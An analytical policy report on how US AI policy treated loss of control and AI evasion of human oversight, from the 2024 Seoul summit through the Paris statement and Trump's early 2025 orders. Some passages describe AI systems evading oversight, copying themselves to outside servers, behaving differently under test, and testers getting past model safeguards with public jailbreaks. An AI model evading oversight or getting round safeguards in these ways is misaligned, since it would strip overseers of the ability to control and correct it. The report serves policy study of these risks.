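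Other critics wanted stronger measures against catastrophic risk. Fortune, citing the Financial Times, reported that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement calling for stricter action on AI's "existential risk to humanity" than either the declaration or Biden's order contained. A commenter discussing *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum was pleased by the number and importance of the countries involved but hoped for later agreements "with teeth".

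A comparison with Teo's session on loss of control supports this complaint. Participants there suggested that governments might need to restrict or even pause some frontier development while safety research continued. The declaration contains no such restriction and does not identify any capability or level of risk at which a developer should stop.

Other assessments were more favourable. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) thought the relationships and trust built around the summit were arguably as important as the commitments. One academic quoted by the University of Oxford considered hype about killer robots harmful and worried more about disinformation, biased public services and cyberattacks, but still called Bletchley "a good start".

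## From Seoul to the change of president, June 2024 to January 2025

The Biden administration had eight months between the Seoul summit and Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025. In the Seoul ministerial statement, it had joined other governments in recognising the risk of AI evading human oversight. They had also promised that, before the Paris summit in February 2025, they would develop proposals for severe-risk thresholds, the levels at which AI capabilities or risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. AISI, the Commerce Department's new testing institute, was responsible for most of the practical work in Washington.

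### Guidance for developers

Two months after Seoul, US AISI published *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024), draft guidance for companies that build powerful models. The draft repeats the full definition of a dual-use foundation model from Biden's executive order, including the clause on evading human control, but it gives advice only on deliberate misuse by people. Its examples of misuse include weapons, cyberattacks and sexual images of children.

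AISI excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination from its guidance and pointed developers to other federal guidance on them. An endnote also excludes "risks from accidental AI harms to public safety". Nor does the guidance cover a misaligned system that escapes its operators without anyone intending it to, because nobody would have misused the system.

The executive order did not make clear whether its control clause was about a person or a model evading oversight. AISI's introduction treats deception as something a person does with a model. It lists the risk that models will "aid deception and obfuscation" as a form of misuse, and "aid" implies that someone is receiving help. The list also omits the order's words "human control or oversight."

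The method is also designed for deliberate misuse by people. A developer starts with "threat profiles", which each specify a malicious actor, a harmful task and the capabilities that would help. One profile might describe a criminal gang that uses a model to find flaws in hospital software and then demands a ransom. The developer estimates how much the model would help the gang compared with existing tools, decides how much risk is unacceptable, and tests the model and its safeguards before release. A model that copied itself to another server without being told to would not fit a threat profile, because there would be no malicious actor. Some of the recommended safeguards, such as protecting the model's weights and releasing it in stages, could still make such an escape harder or less harmful.

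The order's 270-day deadline for guidance fell in July 2024, so US AISI had probably settled the scope of the first draft before the ministers met in Seoul. It had more time to reconsider before the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), but that draft still covered only misuse and excluded accidents. AISI also dropped deception from the examples in the introduction, although the order's definition remained in a footnote and the glossary.

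The second draft adds appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, but none on autonomy. In a table of testing methods, AISI discusses fully autonomous systems, such as a model that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities by itself, but notes that most misuse involves instructions or other help from a malicious actor. AISI also softened its most drastic recommendation. In July it had suggested that a developer without adequate safeguards might "not develop the model at all", and in January it suggested delaying development if necessary.

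Consultation on the second draft opened on 15 January 2025, five days before the inauguration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated guidelines on managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models*. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced that comments were open until 15 March, so the decision about a final version passed to the next administration.

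AISI's guide was about misuse, so it naturally left out other dangers such as loss of control. AISI does not appear to have published a separate document on loss of control before Biden left office.

### The October memorandum

Biden gave AISI a broader task on 24 October 2024 in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The executive order had called for this directive to federal departments. The memorandum attributes AI risks to "deliberate misuse and accidents" and warns that harm could occur without malicious intent.

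The memorandum made AISI the government's main contact with private developers for voluntary safety testing. The tests were to cover risks including cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". The memorandum assigned nuclear risks to the Department of Energy. Within 180 days, if companies cooperated, AISI was to test the capabilities of at least two frontier models before their release.

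| Capability to test | Malicious user or autonomy? |
|---|---|
| Aiding offensive cyber operations | Malicious user |
| Accelerating the development of biological or chemical weapons | Malicious user |
| Autonomously carrying out malicious behaviour | Autonomy, though a person may have given the instruction |
| Automating the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities | Autonomy, though again a person may be directing the work |
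| Other risks that AISI identifies | Left to AISI |

Two of the four named capabilities therefore concern autonomy, a larger share than in the executive order, whose interim reporting list had one item on self-replication. This is the best evidence that the administration did some work on the danger it had recognised at Seoul.

But neither item clearly describes loss of control. A criminal could tell an AI agent to run an extortion campaign from start to finish, and the agent would be autonomously carrying out malicious behaviour while doing what its user wanted. The same words fit an agent that started such a campaign without being asked. AISI had to test for the capability in either case, but the memorandum did not require it to assess how likely a model was to use that capability against its operators' wishes. The Seoul ministers had covered this likelihood with the word "propensity".

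The memorandum also told AISI to issue guidance on five topics:

- measuring capabilities relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and automated cyberattacks;
- addressing societal risks, such as the use of models to harass or impersonate people;
- preventing malicious or improper use;
- testing whether safeguards work;
- managing risk throughout a model's development and deployment.

None of the five topics mentions autonomy, though safeguard testing and general risk management could have included it. The provisions on classified testing required the National Security Agency to build tests for cyber threats, the Department of Energy to build tests for nuclear and radiological threats, and several departments to plan tests for chemical and biological threats. They included no comparable programme for autonomy, which left it to AISI's voluntary, unclassified tests.

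The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) presented the memorandum as building on international progress, including the "clear principles" that governments had outlined at Bletchley and Seoul, without specifying which ones. The order to test two models was also partly based on domestic arrangements, since FedScoop reported that AISI had already reached testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The 180 days ran until 22 April 2025, three months into the next presidency.

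### The published tests

AISI and its British counterpart published two joint evaluations before the change of president. Developers have long since replaced the two models tested, which date from 2024. The results are therefore out of date, but they show what the American institute chose to measure.

The first report, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the institutes tested before its release on 22 October. They tested its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, as well as the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. The safeguard tests covered only misuse. In most cases the American testers got past the built-in safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

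The tests of software and AI development came closest to measuring autonomy. The model, working as an agent, received a task and software tools, reasoned about what to do and proposed a command. The testing environment ran the command and returned the output, and the cycle repeated until the model finished or reached a limit.

The American testers used nine tasks from a public collection called MLAgentBench, in which an agent has to make a machine learning model better or faster. One task was to train a system to identify marine wildlife in underwater photographs. The agent had five attempts at each task, with up to 60 messages per attempt. A score of 0 per cent meant no improvement on a simple baseline, and 100 per cent generally meant matching the best human result.

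The British institute used 14 groups of tasks, just over half of them adapted from METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems. METR's trials with human experts suggested that the tasks would take a person between 5 minutes and 20 hours. The tasks included repairing faulty servers, finding errors in a training program, and building a fake version of Anthropic's programming interface that would steal users' access keys.

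In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published similar tests of OpenAI's o1. The table gives the headline scores from both reports.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving machine learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| Machine learning (UK) | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
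| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The differences are less impressive than they look. In the first report's detailed results, the best comparison model in the American test scored 46 per cent, not the 48 per cent given in the summary, and the new Sonnet's lead over even that lower score was not statistically significant. The British machine learning scores for Sonnet come from only two kinds of task, both of which would take a human expert at least an hour, and the model almost always failed. On the fake programming interface, the new Sonnet succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts and its predecessor in 50 per cent.

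These experiments measured whether a model could do long technical tasks without help. That ability matters for loss of control, since a system that cannot repair a server is unlikely to keep itself running on one against its operators' wishes. But none of the listed tasks tested whether a model would deceive its supervisors, copy itself or resist being switched off.

The institutes said they ran this group of tests mainly to understand AI progress and risks generally, and to learn how a general-purpose model might help someone build a specialised harmful one, such as a model for cyberattacks. The second reason closely matches the fourth capability in Biden's memorandum. UK AISI was more direct about control in a description of planned research, where it said it would outline safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting) "focusing on risks from loss of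 control and autonomy".

### San Francisco and the missing thresholds

The day after the Sonnet report came out, the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Raimondo had announced the network at Seoul. According to TIME, the network's members included institutes from nine countries, among them the United States, Britain, France, Japan and Kenya. The European Union also took part.

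Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes endorsed a two-page *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). They wanted risk assessments to be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. For example, developers should assess risks before and after they release a system, and document their methods so that outsiders can check the results.

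The statement does not mention loss of control. Its closest phrase is about how people can use and misuse advanced systems "accidentally or intentionally". It cites the Bletchley Declaration, another text from Seoul on cooperation in safety science, and the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but not the ministerial statement that contained the wording on human oversight.

The statement's omission of loss of control is weak evidence about American priorities. According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Office coordinated the text with Britain, which had put loss of control on the agenda at Bletchley. The statement also does not name biological weapons or cyberattacks, because its subject is how to assess risks in general.

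The network's other work at the time did not deal directly with loss of control either. Its announcements included more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had run a joint trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, using established tests that included school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages. The network acknowledged that some of these tests were probably too easy to reveal differences between leading models, but the trial's aim was to practise testing together.

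The San Francisco meeting, less than three months before the Paris summit, was an obvious opportunity to make progress on the thresholds. The joint statement mentions thresholds only as one example of the criteria an assessor might use. It proposes no level of capability or risk, and it leaves members free to adapt assessments to their own rules. A useful proposal on loss of control would have been much more specific, and might have set out, for instance, how reliably a model would have to copy itself to an outside server and avoid detection before governments considered the risk severe.

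Governments do not appear to have published a joint proposal of this kind before Paris. Officials may have exchanged drafts in private, but publicly the promise made at Seoul seems to have lapsed. The computing threshold in Biden's executive order does not fulfil that promise, since it came earlier and determined only which companies had to report.

In its draft guidance, AISI asked developers to set thresholds for misuse risk. Each company would decide for itself what level was unacceptable, after weighing the model's benefits. The thresholds did not cover the risk of a model evading oversight by itself.

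### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley had also commissioned a scientific review of advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, nine days after Trump took office. Almost 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD.

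The January 2025 edition treated loss of control as a risk in its own right. It divided harms into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and placed loss of control under malfunctions, alongside bias and unreliable output. AISI took nearly the opposite approach, treating the absence of a malicious user as a reason to leave a danger out.

The experts broadly agreed that existing general-purpose AI could not cause loss of control in the report's strict sense. They disagreed widely about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought its probability modest but the possible harm severe enough to deserve attention. The report noted some recent progress in relevant abilities, such as using computers autonomously and finding ways around oversight, but this did not settle whether future systems would use those abilities against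 the people in charge.

The United States was among the countries that nominated a member of the report's advisory panel. This was a weaker form of support than endorsing a summit declaration, because the independent writers controlled the content and the report did not claim to represent any government's view. Most of the work took place under Biden, so the publication date does not make the report a statement of Trump's policy. Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the second edition, published in February 2026. The report is long, so this refusal does not show that the United States objected to the chapter on loss of control in particular.

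### The priority before Trump

The US government was already prioritizing misuse in practice when Biden left office. Both drafts of the US AI Safety Institute's (AISI) main guidance for developers were about misuse and explicitly excluded accidents. The October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI assigned classified testing for weapons and cyberattack risks to several departments, but assigned testing for AI autonomy only to AISI.

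The strongest evidence that the administration had not abandoned the subject is the memorandum's order to test autonomy, together with the agent tests AISI was already running. With more time, AISI might have developed those tests into direct measurements of whether models evade oversight. The institute was only about a year old, and misuse was an easier place to start, because testers can ask a model for help with a cyberattack and grade the answer. Testing a model's own tendencies is harder, particularly if the model might behave differently when it detects a test.

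These practical reasons may explain the priority, but AISI's guidance, at least, had no section on loss of control for Trump's officials to remove.

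## The Paris statement, February 2025

The statement that the United States declined to sign in Paris does not mention loss of control, misalignment, the evasion of human oversight or deliberate misuse. The French presidency released the text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), on 11 February 2025. The word "risks" appears once, in the governments' promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", which mostly means disinformation.

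### What the statement covers

"Safe" and "safety" appear more often, but always in general terms. The governments twice call for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy". They also want a "global reflection" on AI governance covering "questions of safety" along with sustainable development, intellectual property and several other subjects. These phrases could apply to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice as easily as to a system that resists being switched off.

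The fifth paragraph comes closest to loss of control. In it, the governments commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and note the voluntary commitments launched there. The earlier declarations contain wording on control, but the governments did not repeat it in Paris. They also write that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", which is the name technology companies use for the teams that deal with scams, harassment and other abuse on their platforms. The drafters may have meant something similar, since they went on to information integrity.

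The statement does not mention frontier AI or the International AI Safety Report, which had come out less than two weeks earlier. It also omits the severe-risk thresholds that governments at Seoul had promised to work on before Paris, as Transformer pointed out when it published the leaked draft.

Most of the six paragraphs are about other subjects:

- access to AI, including narrower digital divides and help for developing countries to build their own capacity;
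- the environment, including an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency;
- work, including a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs;
- markets, where the governments favour open models and want to avoid "market concentration";
- rights, including gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection;
- the United Nations, where they reaffirm plans for a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel.

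Nine countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya, also founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. A footnote limits the whole statement to civil uses of AI.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does it name loss of control? | No. |
| Where does it locate the cause of danger? | Nowhere. It names a risk to information integrity but not its source. |
| Does it attach any action? | None on control. The new initiatives concern public-interest AI, energy and jobs. |
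| Did the United States endorse it? | No. |

### How France changed the agenda

France had dropped "safety" from the summit's title by May 2024, more than five months before the American election, so Trump's victory does not explain why the summit moved away from safety. In the passage on thresholds that Transformer quotes, the Seoul ministers already referred to the "AI Action Summit in France".

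The European Union's papers also show a wider agenda. A Council of the EU note of 4 February 2025 lists five topics: AI for public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The European Commission had told member states in November that it intended to endorse the summit's statements, and on 2 December they authorised it to negotiate.

France had several reasons for the change. According to CSIS, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and attract investment, and he announced commitments of more than €109 billion for AI in France. He also wanted a much larger event. The British summit was capped at 100 people from 30 countries, while Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to CSIS. Many of those countries were more immediately interested in access to AI than in how frontier models behave. Transformer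 reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

Some of the move away from safety came late. According to *Paris AI Action Summit Nationalism Beats Out Multilateralism* (2025), a note by the consultancy DGA Group, safety was one of the summit's five tracks, but its panels disappeared from the official programme at the last minute. A panel on the International AI Safety Report became a side event. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that organisations hastily arranged sessions in hotels around the city to discuss security threats. Some of these side events dealt with loss of human control, according to CSIS. Ó hÉigeartaigh saw the summit partly as an adjustment to political realities after the American election. That might explain the late changes, but not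 the ones France made in 2024.

The wording on risk was in place well before the summit opened. The paragraph on trust and safety in the draft of 30 January, which Business Recorder also reported, is identical to the one in the final text. The same paragraph appears in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which is dated 7 February, three days after the Commission submitted its final version.

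At least one sentence changed after 7 February. In the European version, participants said they had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final text, as in the January draft, they only take note of efforts and discussions in other forums. Negotiators were still making small edits at the end, but they could not have removed anything about control, because none of the three versions mentions it.

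The earliest draft known to have gone to EU member states dates from 14 January, six days before Trump took office. France's choice of topics makes it unlikely that this draft mentioned loss of control, and nothing suggests that negotiators deleted such a passage by the end of the month. That can't be ruled out, however, because the draft's wording does not appear to be public.

### Who signed

Reports differ on the number of signatories. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) reported more than 60 governments, and CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs. The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, reprinted from the Guardian, gave the number as 60.

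The French list of 11 February has 73 numbered entries. The first 58 are states, but Estonia appears twice, so there are 57 states. The other 15 are organisations, including the United Nations, the AI company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po. The European Commission is entry 61, which may be where the figure of 61 came from.

The Prime Minister of Canada published a copy of the statement that adds Cambodia and lists Estonia only once. Its 60 signatories are 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The French presidency had said that more countries might sign after the summit, so Cambodia may have signed later.

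Neither list includes the United States or Britain. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are missing too. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several Bletchley countries had refused to sign, but a government could also be missing because it had not taken part in the negotiations or had not yet decided.

The statement contained almost no safety measures. Semafor's headline called it an "AI safety declaration", which misleadingly suggests that the United States rejected a set of such measures.

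### Vance's speech

Vice President JD Vance spoke at the summit on 11 February, in his first major address abroad. He began by telling the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, which he described as "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". The transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) gives his four main points:

1. The administration would keep American AI technology the "gold standard" worldwide and make the United States the preferred partner of other countries and businesses.
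2. Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
3. AI must remain free of ideological bias, and American AI must not become a tool for authoritarian censorship.
4. The administration would follow a "pro-worker growth path", so that AI created jobs in the United States.

None of these points concerns the danger of AI systems themselves. In about 15 minutes, Vance used the word "safety" five times, mostly to criticise excessive interest in it. He said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He used the word "control" once, when warning that large companies might use AI to control people's thoughts.

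Vance argued against safety regulation in particular on the grounds that large companies that already dominate a market often ask for strict rules, so governments should ask whether a rule would benefit the public or the companies. Smaller competitors may struggle to pay for compliance, so this is a reasonable question to ask about any proposed law. But a company can have a selfish reason to warn about a real danger, so the argument does not help to determine whether people could lose control of AI.

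Vance did take misuse seriously. He accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and to stop adversaries from acquiring "AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". In each case the danger comes from a hostile government that has the technology.

Vance made the same assumption in his closing story. The day before, he had held a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". He then said that people might also consider AI dangerous, and warned against holding back.

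A sabre has no aims and does nothing unless someone swings it. If AI is like a sabre, the remedy is to keep it away from bad people and let good people have plenty of it. The comparison works fairly well for misuse but does not account for loss of control, which could happen even when the operator means well. It also makes American leadership in AI a protection, whereas someone worried about misalignment would see the most advanced American laboratories as places where the problem might begin.

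Vance's story came at the end of a speech, so it would be unfair to treat it as a definition of AI risk. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had also talked about "the wrong hands" at Bletchley, but unlike Vance, she had separately mentioned systems that might not operate as intended.

Vance conceded that his argument did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but said that "focus matters". He did not specify which concerns remained, and they could include loss of control. The speech therefore does not show that the administration had rejected the risk, only that Vance did not include loss of control among its priorities.

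Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 executive order three weeks before the summit, and with it the definition that included evasion of human control. Vance said the administration was still developing its own AI action plan.

### The reasons for refusing

The US government gave no official explanation at the time for not signing, as Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* and the Irish Examiner both reported. When asked whether Britain was following the American lead, the British prime minister's spokesperson replied that his government was "not aware of the US reasons or position". Vance did not mention the statement in his speech.

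Most accounts of the American position therefore rely on unnamed sources or on inference. Before the summit, Transformer wrote that the emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability made an American signature doubtful. *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, a newspaper report from the day of the refusal, stated that the Trump administration had opposed the words "inclusive and sustainable" and had pushed to remove such language. heise online's *AI summit in Paris* attributed a similar account to Politico. CSIS wrote that the United States "reportedly chafed" at the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment and at too much emphasis on multilateralism.

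Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, explained the US refusal by listing the objections to regulation and ideological bias in Vance's speech. A source close to the organisers told PYMNTS that they had expected the refusal because of American resistance to strict regulation. An analysis in Worldcrunch argued that the problem was the worldview rather than the wording, and that Washington was abandoning multilateral diplomacy in general.

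One report connects the American position to extreme risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that, according to the Times, the United States had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. This account is second-hand, and the final text refers to both the environment and the United Nations. If the United States made all three demands, France met only the one about existential risk. American officials could have made that demand between the inauguration on 20 January and the draft of 30 January, but France's earlier choices are enough to explain the omission.

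The reported objections can be checked against the final text.

| Reported objection | Is it in the statement? | Basis for the report |
|---|---|---|
| "Inclusive" and "sustainable" AI | Yes, including in the title | News reports that name no official |
| The environment | Yes, in the passages on sustainability and energy | CSIS and the second-hand Times account |
| The United Nations and multilateralism | Yes, throughout | CSIS, Worldcrunch and the second-hand Times account |
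| Strict regulation | Barely. It refers to "policy standards" but proposes no new rules | Vance's speech and an unnamed source |
| Existential risk | No | The second-hand Times account |

The most plausible explanation for the US refusal to sign is its objection to "inclusive" and "sustainable". This fits the statement's text, several outlets reported it, and the publication Transformer had expected it before the summit. Concern about regulation is a weaker explanation, since a government could have signed the statement without changing any laws.

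The governments' promise to keep working on "information integrity", the one risk they named, may also have bothered Washington. Vance criticised European rules on "so-called misinformation" and called it a mistake to stop adults from reading opinions that a government considers false. The press accounts, however, concentrate on other wording.

Vance could have accepted some of the rest of the statement. He wanted small companies to be able to compete fairly with large ones, and the signatories wanted to avoid market concentration. He also talked at length about energy and benefits for workers, both priorities in the statement. CSIS observed that the administration clearly agreed with Macron's decision to talk more about opportunity and less about risk.

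### The American delegation

The US delegation did not include staff from AISI, the government's AI testing body, which some observers could take as a further sign that Washington had lost interest in safety. According to Reuters' *Trump’s Paris AI summit delegation won’t include AI Safety Institute staff*, the administration cancelled the trips of officials from the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security, including AISI representatives. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy confirmed that two of its officials, Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan, would attend with Vance.

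The reports of the cancellations are less certain than the names of those two officials, because they come from anonymous sources and the departments did not immediately comment. The sources cautioned that the absence probably reflected the change of administration at the Commerce Department. AISI had no director at the time. The sources also said American delegates might still join discussions of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States chaired.

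The report came out before the summit, so it describes planned attendance, not final attendance. It suggests that the Americans in Paris had less technical knowledge of AI testing than they might have had. It is not good evidence that anyone excluded AISI to keep loss of control off the agenda, particularly since France had already largely removed the topic.

### Britain's different complaint

Britain also declined to sign, but explained why. The prime minister's spokesman said Britain agreed with much of the text but had not signed because the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Britain joined agreements on sustainable AI and cybersecurity at the same summit, so the word "sustainable" was evidently not the obstacle.

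A British government source told PYMNTS that Britain had been unable to amend specific language in the text, and that the summit had taken a different approach from Bletchley's. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, represented Britain in Paris. He had been much more direct than Vance about control. RUSI's article quotes him as calling the loss of "oversight and control of advanced AI systems" potentially catastrophic and something to avoid at all costs.

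However, Britain's official explanation did not mention loss of control. "National security" might include it, but could equally mean cyberattacks or terrorism. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

Not everyone accepted the British government's explanation for refusing to sign the declaration. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* described the refusal as partly a strategic alignment with the United States. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to see what in the text the government disagreed with. According to the Irish Examiner, the fact-checking organisation Full Fact warned that Britain risked its credibility as a leader in trustworthy AI. The trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed the decision because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners, according to the BBC's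 *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

Britain may have disliked the text for its own reasons and also found it easier to refuse because the United States was refusing. But the two governments' stated complaints would have required different changes. A strong section on security might have satisfied Britain, but if the press reports are right, the United States would still have objected to the language on inclusivity and sustainability.

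### Arguments for and against the refusal

Supporters of the American position made two arguments. One was that the statement was not worth signing. Herbie Bradley, who used to work at the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes", with nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. He thought that signing would not serve the new administration's interests and that Britain should consider refusing too. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks, also urged countries not to sign because it considered the declaration too vague and unambitious.

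The other argument was about AI policy as a whole. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for rejecting precautionary regulation in favour of "permissionless innovation", in which developers can generally try new things without asking a regulator first. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a move away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called Vance's speech the most forceful by any leader on the opportunities in AI. On this view, caution also does harm, because people wait longer for better medicine or more productive work while governments discuss dangers that may never arise.

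Permissionless innovation works best when people can notice a harm and repair it. If a program gives bad investment advice, for example, its developer can fix the program and compensate the customers. People could not repair the harm this way after losing control of AI. Those who consider that danger remote can still prefer Vance's approach, but anyone who thinks it likely within a few years has good reason to want precautions first.

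This second argument has little to do with the Paris text, because signing would not have required the United States to approve models before release or to slow their development. A supporter could plausibly answer that vague promises become the basis for later rules and that it is easier to refuse at the start, though Vance did not make this argument about the statement.

Critics worried about the wider effect on cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the most direct route to losing control of a very advanced system is a race in which leading countries neglect safety to get ahead. He thought no international arrangement could prevent such a race without the United States. Matt Warman, a former British digital minister and a director of UKAI, accepted the case for attracting American investment but expected the failure to agree on wording to lead to further disagreements. China's signature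 made the lack of an American one more conspicuous, since both countries had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

Much of the criticism was about the summit itself. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI told Transformer that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the event a "missed opportunity". Neither complaint is a reason for the United States to have signed. eTrade for all, by contrast, counted the end of Bletchley's focus on risk among the summit's achievements.

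The critics are right that the American position made cooperation on extreme risks harder, but Vance's speech probably contributed more to this than the refusal to sign. The statement did not mention these risks, so an American signature would have done little to address them. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself thought that a narrower effort on the security of the most advanced models might suit Vance's policy better than another broad summit, because it would not need rules for the whole of society.

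### Whether the earlier endorsements still stood

The United States' refusal to sign the Paris statement did not withdraw its endorsements of the Bletchley and Seoul texts. The British government's page for the Bletchley Declaration, updated on 13 February 2025, two days after the refusal, still lists the United States among the participating countries. This is not proof of the American view, because Britain would have had little reason to remove a country without a request. But the United States does not appear to have asked to be removed or announced that it no longer supported either text.

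The Trump administration had revoked Biden's executive order, but it did not openly renounce the summit declarations. Officials may have seen no need to, since the declarations were not binding.

Britain's refusal also supports the conclusion that declining to sign in Paris did not cancel a government's earlier endorsements. Nobody seems to have suggested that Britain had withdrawn from the Bletchley declaration, which it had largely shaped as host. By the same reasoning, France did not renounce the Bletchley wording on control by leaving that subject out of its own statement.

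The governments that signed the Paris statement commended the two earlier summits, and the United States declined to sign. This is weak evidence that it disapproved of those summits, because the praise was one sentence in a text that Washington reportedly disliked for other reasons. In February 2025 another government could still have cited the earlier American endorsement of wording on loss of control, but it would have had less reason to expect the new administration to act on it.

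## The domestic redefinition of AI risk, January to July 2025

When JD Vance spoke in Paris, the Trump administration had cancelled Biden's definition of dangerous AI models but had not written its own. The official texts give this order of events:

- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Executive Order 14110, and with it the definition that included evasion of human control.
- **23 January:** Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which makes "dominance" in AI the national policy and calls for an action plan.
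- **11 February:** France publishes the Paris statement without an American signature.
- **3 June:** The Commerce Department announces that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) will become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **23 July:** The White House releases America's AI Action Plan.

The US refusal to sign in Paris in February came before the definitions of June and July, so it cannot have resulted from them, although they may reflect views that officials already held in February.

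### The revocation

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order with one line of the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 orders and memoranda. The AI order is 59th on the list, between an order about COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one about sanctions in the West Bank.

Trump's stated reasons for the revocation were diversity programmes, immigration and "climate extremism". He gave no reason specific to AI and named no AI risk. He revoked all of Biden's order, including the parts on visas and hospitals, so the revocation does not show that he objected to the clause on evading human control. It also removed the definition's examples about weapons and cyberattacks. The administration was naming both of those dangers again by June, but it did not bring back the example about control.

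Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, which had directed AISI to test models for autonomy, was not on the list. But Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to cancel.

### Executive Order 14179

Three days later Trump set out his own AI policy in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order does not use the words "risk" or "safety". It takes its definition of AI from an existing law and has no separate category for dangerous models.

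Bias is therefore the only fault in AI systems that Trump's order names, and the word "engineered" implies that somebody put it there. Caleb Withers, who helped annotate the later Action Plan in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), pointed out that a model's behaviour often emerges in training without its developer deliberately choosing it. A model might lean towards certain opinions because they are common in the most useful training data. If so, some of the bias that the order treats as a political problem caused by people is unintended, which makes it a mild form of misalignment.

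The order required officials to review everything that departments had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The review presumably covered AISI's guidance on misuse. Officials also had 180 days, until 22 July, to give the president an action plan.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a December order, he wrote that he had revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry" pursuant to Order 14179, but Order 14179 itself refers to Biden's order as already revoked.

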